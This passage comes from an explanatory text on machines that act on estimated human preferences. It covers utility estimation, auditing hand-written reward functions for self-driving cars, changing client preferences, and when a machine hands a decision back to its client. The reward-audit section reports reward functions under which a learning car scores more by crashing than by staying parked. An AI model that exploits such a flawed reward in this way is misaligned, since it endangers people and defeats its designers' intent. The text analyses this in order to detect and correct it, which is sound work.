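In the test, a simulated person valued the best gain 1.023 times as much as the worst loss. The estimate of this ratio from ten questions of the third type was 1.019. The researchers then used the worst-case model to predict 100 new choices between a lottery and a sure amount, and repeated the test 20 times. With 50 questions of each of the other three types, the model predicted up to 98% of the choices correctly when the weights in the worst-case calculation stayed at their estimates. Also letting the weights vary made little difference.

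That is a high rate, but it took about 160 questions, and every answer followed the simulated person's true functions. A real client's inconsistent answers would lower the rate. The simulated person's value function also had the shape the method assumes, convex for losses and concave for gains. The test shows that the method can separate values from weights under ideal conditions, but not that it would protect a real investor.

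### Auditing the machine's own objective

Indifference points can also reveal mistakes in the function a machine maximizes, even when a designer wrote that function by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to check reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. These functions score what happens on a trip, and a learning program looks for the way of driving that scores highest.

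They compared three results: the car arrives, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. If G is the total reward, the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the chance p of arriving safely is

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

At that point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash. Since the trip with the crash covers half the distance, a route of d kilometres gives

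kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) · d

A penalty for crashing can be much larger than the reward for arriving and still be too small to prevent terrible driving. For example, suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 90 and staying parked earns nothing. Then p is 0.9, and the car scores more by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 95 kilometres. To make the car stay parked unless it crashes less than once every 100,000 kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 100,000 points.

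The calculation was possible for nine reward functions. Seven scored crashing halfway through the trip higher than staying parked, so no crash rate would make the car stay parked. The other two had indifference points, but both allowed a higher crash rate than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. The stricter one allowed 2,000 times that rate. Since the estimate assumes that being drunk raises the risk 37-fold, this is about 74,000 times the rate for sober drivers of the same age.

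The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, so they make people look somewhat safer than they are. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But neither point could account for a gap this large.

A designer might object that a realistic penalty would teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move, because it would crash too often. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They also found that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, rather than rewarding only the results of good driving. One reward function penalized lane changes, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. A learning program that maximizes such a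 reward can drive worse as a result, much as the machine with model B found the lottery that its model overrated.

The same audit works for an adviser. A common portfolio formula takes the expected payoff in dollars and subtracts its variance multiplied by a risk aversion coefficient. A coefficient of 0.0032 reproduces the client's indifference point of $42 for an even chance of $100, because 50 − 0.0032 · 2,500 = 42. For an even chance of $1,000, the same formula gives 500 − 0.0032 · 250,000, or −$300, so the machine would pay $300 to avoid a lottery that can't lose money. A designer can find this error in a minute, without involving a client, by calculating a few indifference points far from the original question.

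### When preferences change

A model that was right last year may be wrong now if the client has since retired or had a child. Chen and Liu distinguish two reasons why people answer the same question differently. Their utility may depend on their circumstances, or they may have made an error.

To tell a change in preferences from ordinary errors, the machine can repeat some old questions and compare the answers with the client's usual consistency. Suppose a client repeats 80% of choices within one session, but only 13 of 20 after a year. Errors alone would produce a result this low about 9% of the time, which is reason to ask more questions but not enough evidence to replace the model. The evidence for a change is stronger if the changed answers nearly all move in one direction, such as toward more caution, than if the same number are scattered.

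Maximum Utility Split handles changes in a client's preferences badly, because Chen and colleagues assume the utility function stays the same. In an earlier example, the client's answers placed u(50) between 0.5 and 0.625. If the client becomes more cautious and the true value rises to 0.7, the old answers still exclude it from the ambiguity set.

A statistical model can give older answers less weight. If the weight of an answer halves every year and the client answers a question every four weeks, the model never has the equivalent of more than about 19 fresh answers, so it stays current but noisy. A known event is a better reason to discount old answers. The machine can ask the client whether anything important has changed and, if it has, start again with wider uncertainty.

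Some clients waver without changing permanently. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) argues for using the average utility in such cases instead of the worst one. A client who follows models A and B equally often values a 10% chance of $100 at about $15.36 on average, so a machine that averages these certainty equivalents would narrowly refuse the offer of $15. Averaging makes sense for small decisions that repeat, because good and bad outcomes even out over time, which cannot happen with a single decision about retirement savings.

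### When to hand the decision back

The regret calculation gives a first rule: the machine can act alone when the client's largest possible loss is no more than the cost of interrupting them. Suppose that an interruption costs the client the equivalent of $2. If someone offers less than $7.60 for the 10% chance of $100, the client can lose at most $2 by keeping it. If the offer is above $23.11, they can lose at most $2 by selling. Between those amounts, the machine should ask. If it has a probability for each model, it can use the expected loss instead of the largest and will interrupt less often.

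This rule protects the client only if one of the models in the set is right. If a client values the lottery at $1, the calculated regret is wrong however well the machine compares models A and B. The machine should hold back some of the client's answers and test the models on them. If even the best model predicts little better than a simple baseline, the machine should not use any of them to make large decisions.

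It should also hand back decisions that are far outside the range of its questions. Answers about losses of $40 to $60 are weak evidence of how a client would treat a loss of $1,000, as the two clients with different values of λ showed. It should do the same when the choice depends on whether the client's probability weights are a mistake or a preference, since more lottery questions can't settle that.

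Handing a decision back to the person doesn't guarantee a good result. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people were no better than chance at picking which of two agents would match their own choices. So the machine should ask about the decision itself, not which model to trust. For the offer of $15, it could explain that nine out of ten such lotteries pay nothing, and that the client should sell only if they would rather have $15 than a one-in-ten chance of $100.

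If the client doesn't reply before an offer expires, the machine needs a rule the client approved in advance, such as a limit on how much it can sell without permission. If only one option can be reversed cheaply, the machine should usually take that one and ask the client again later.
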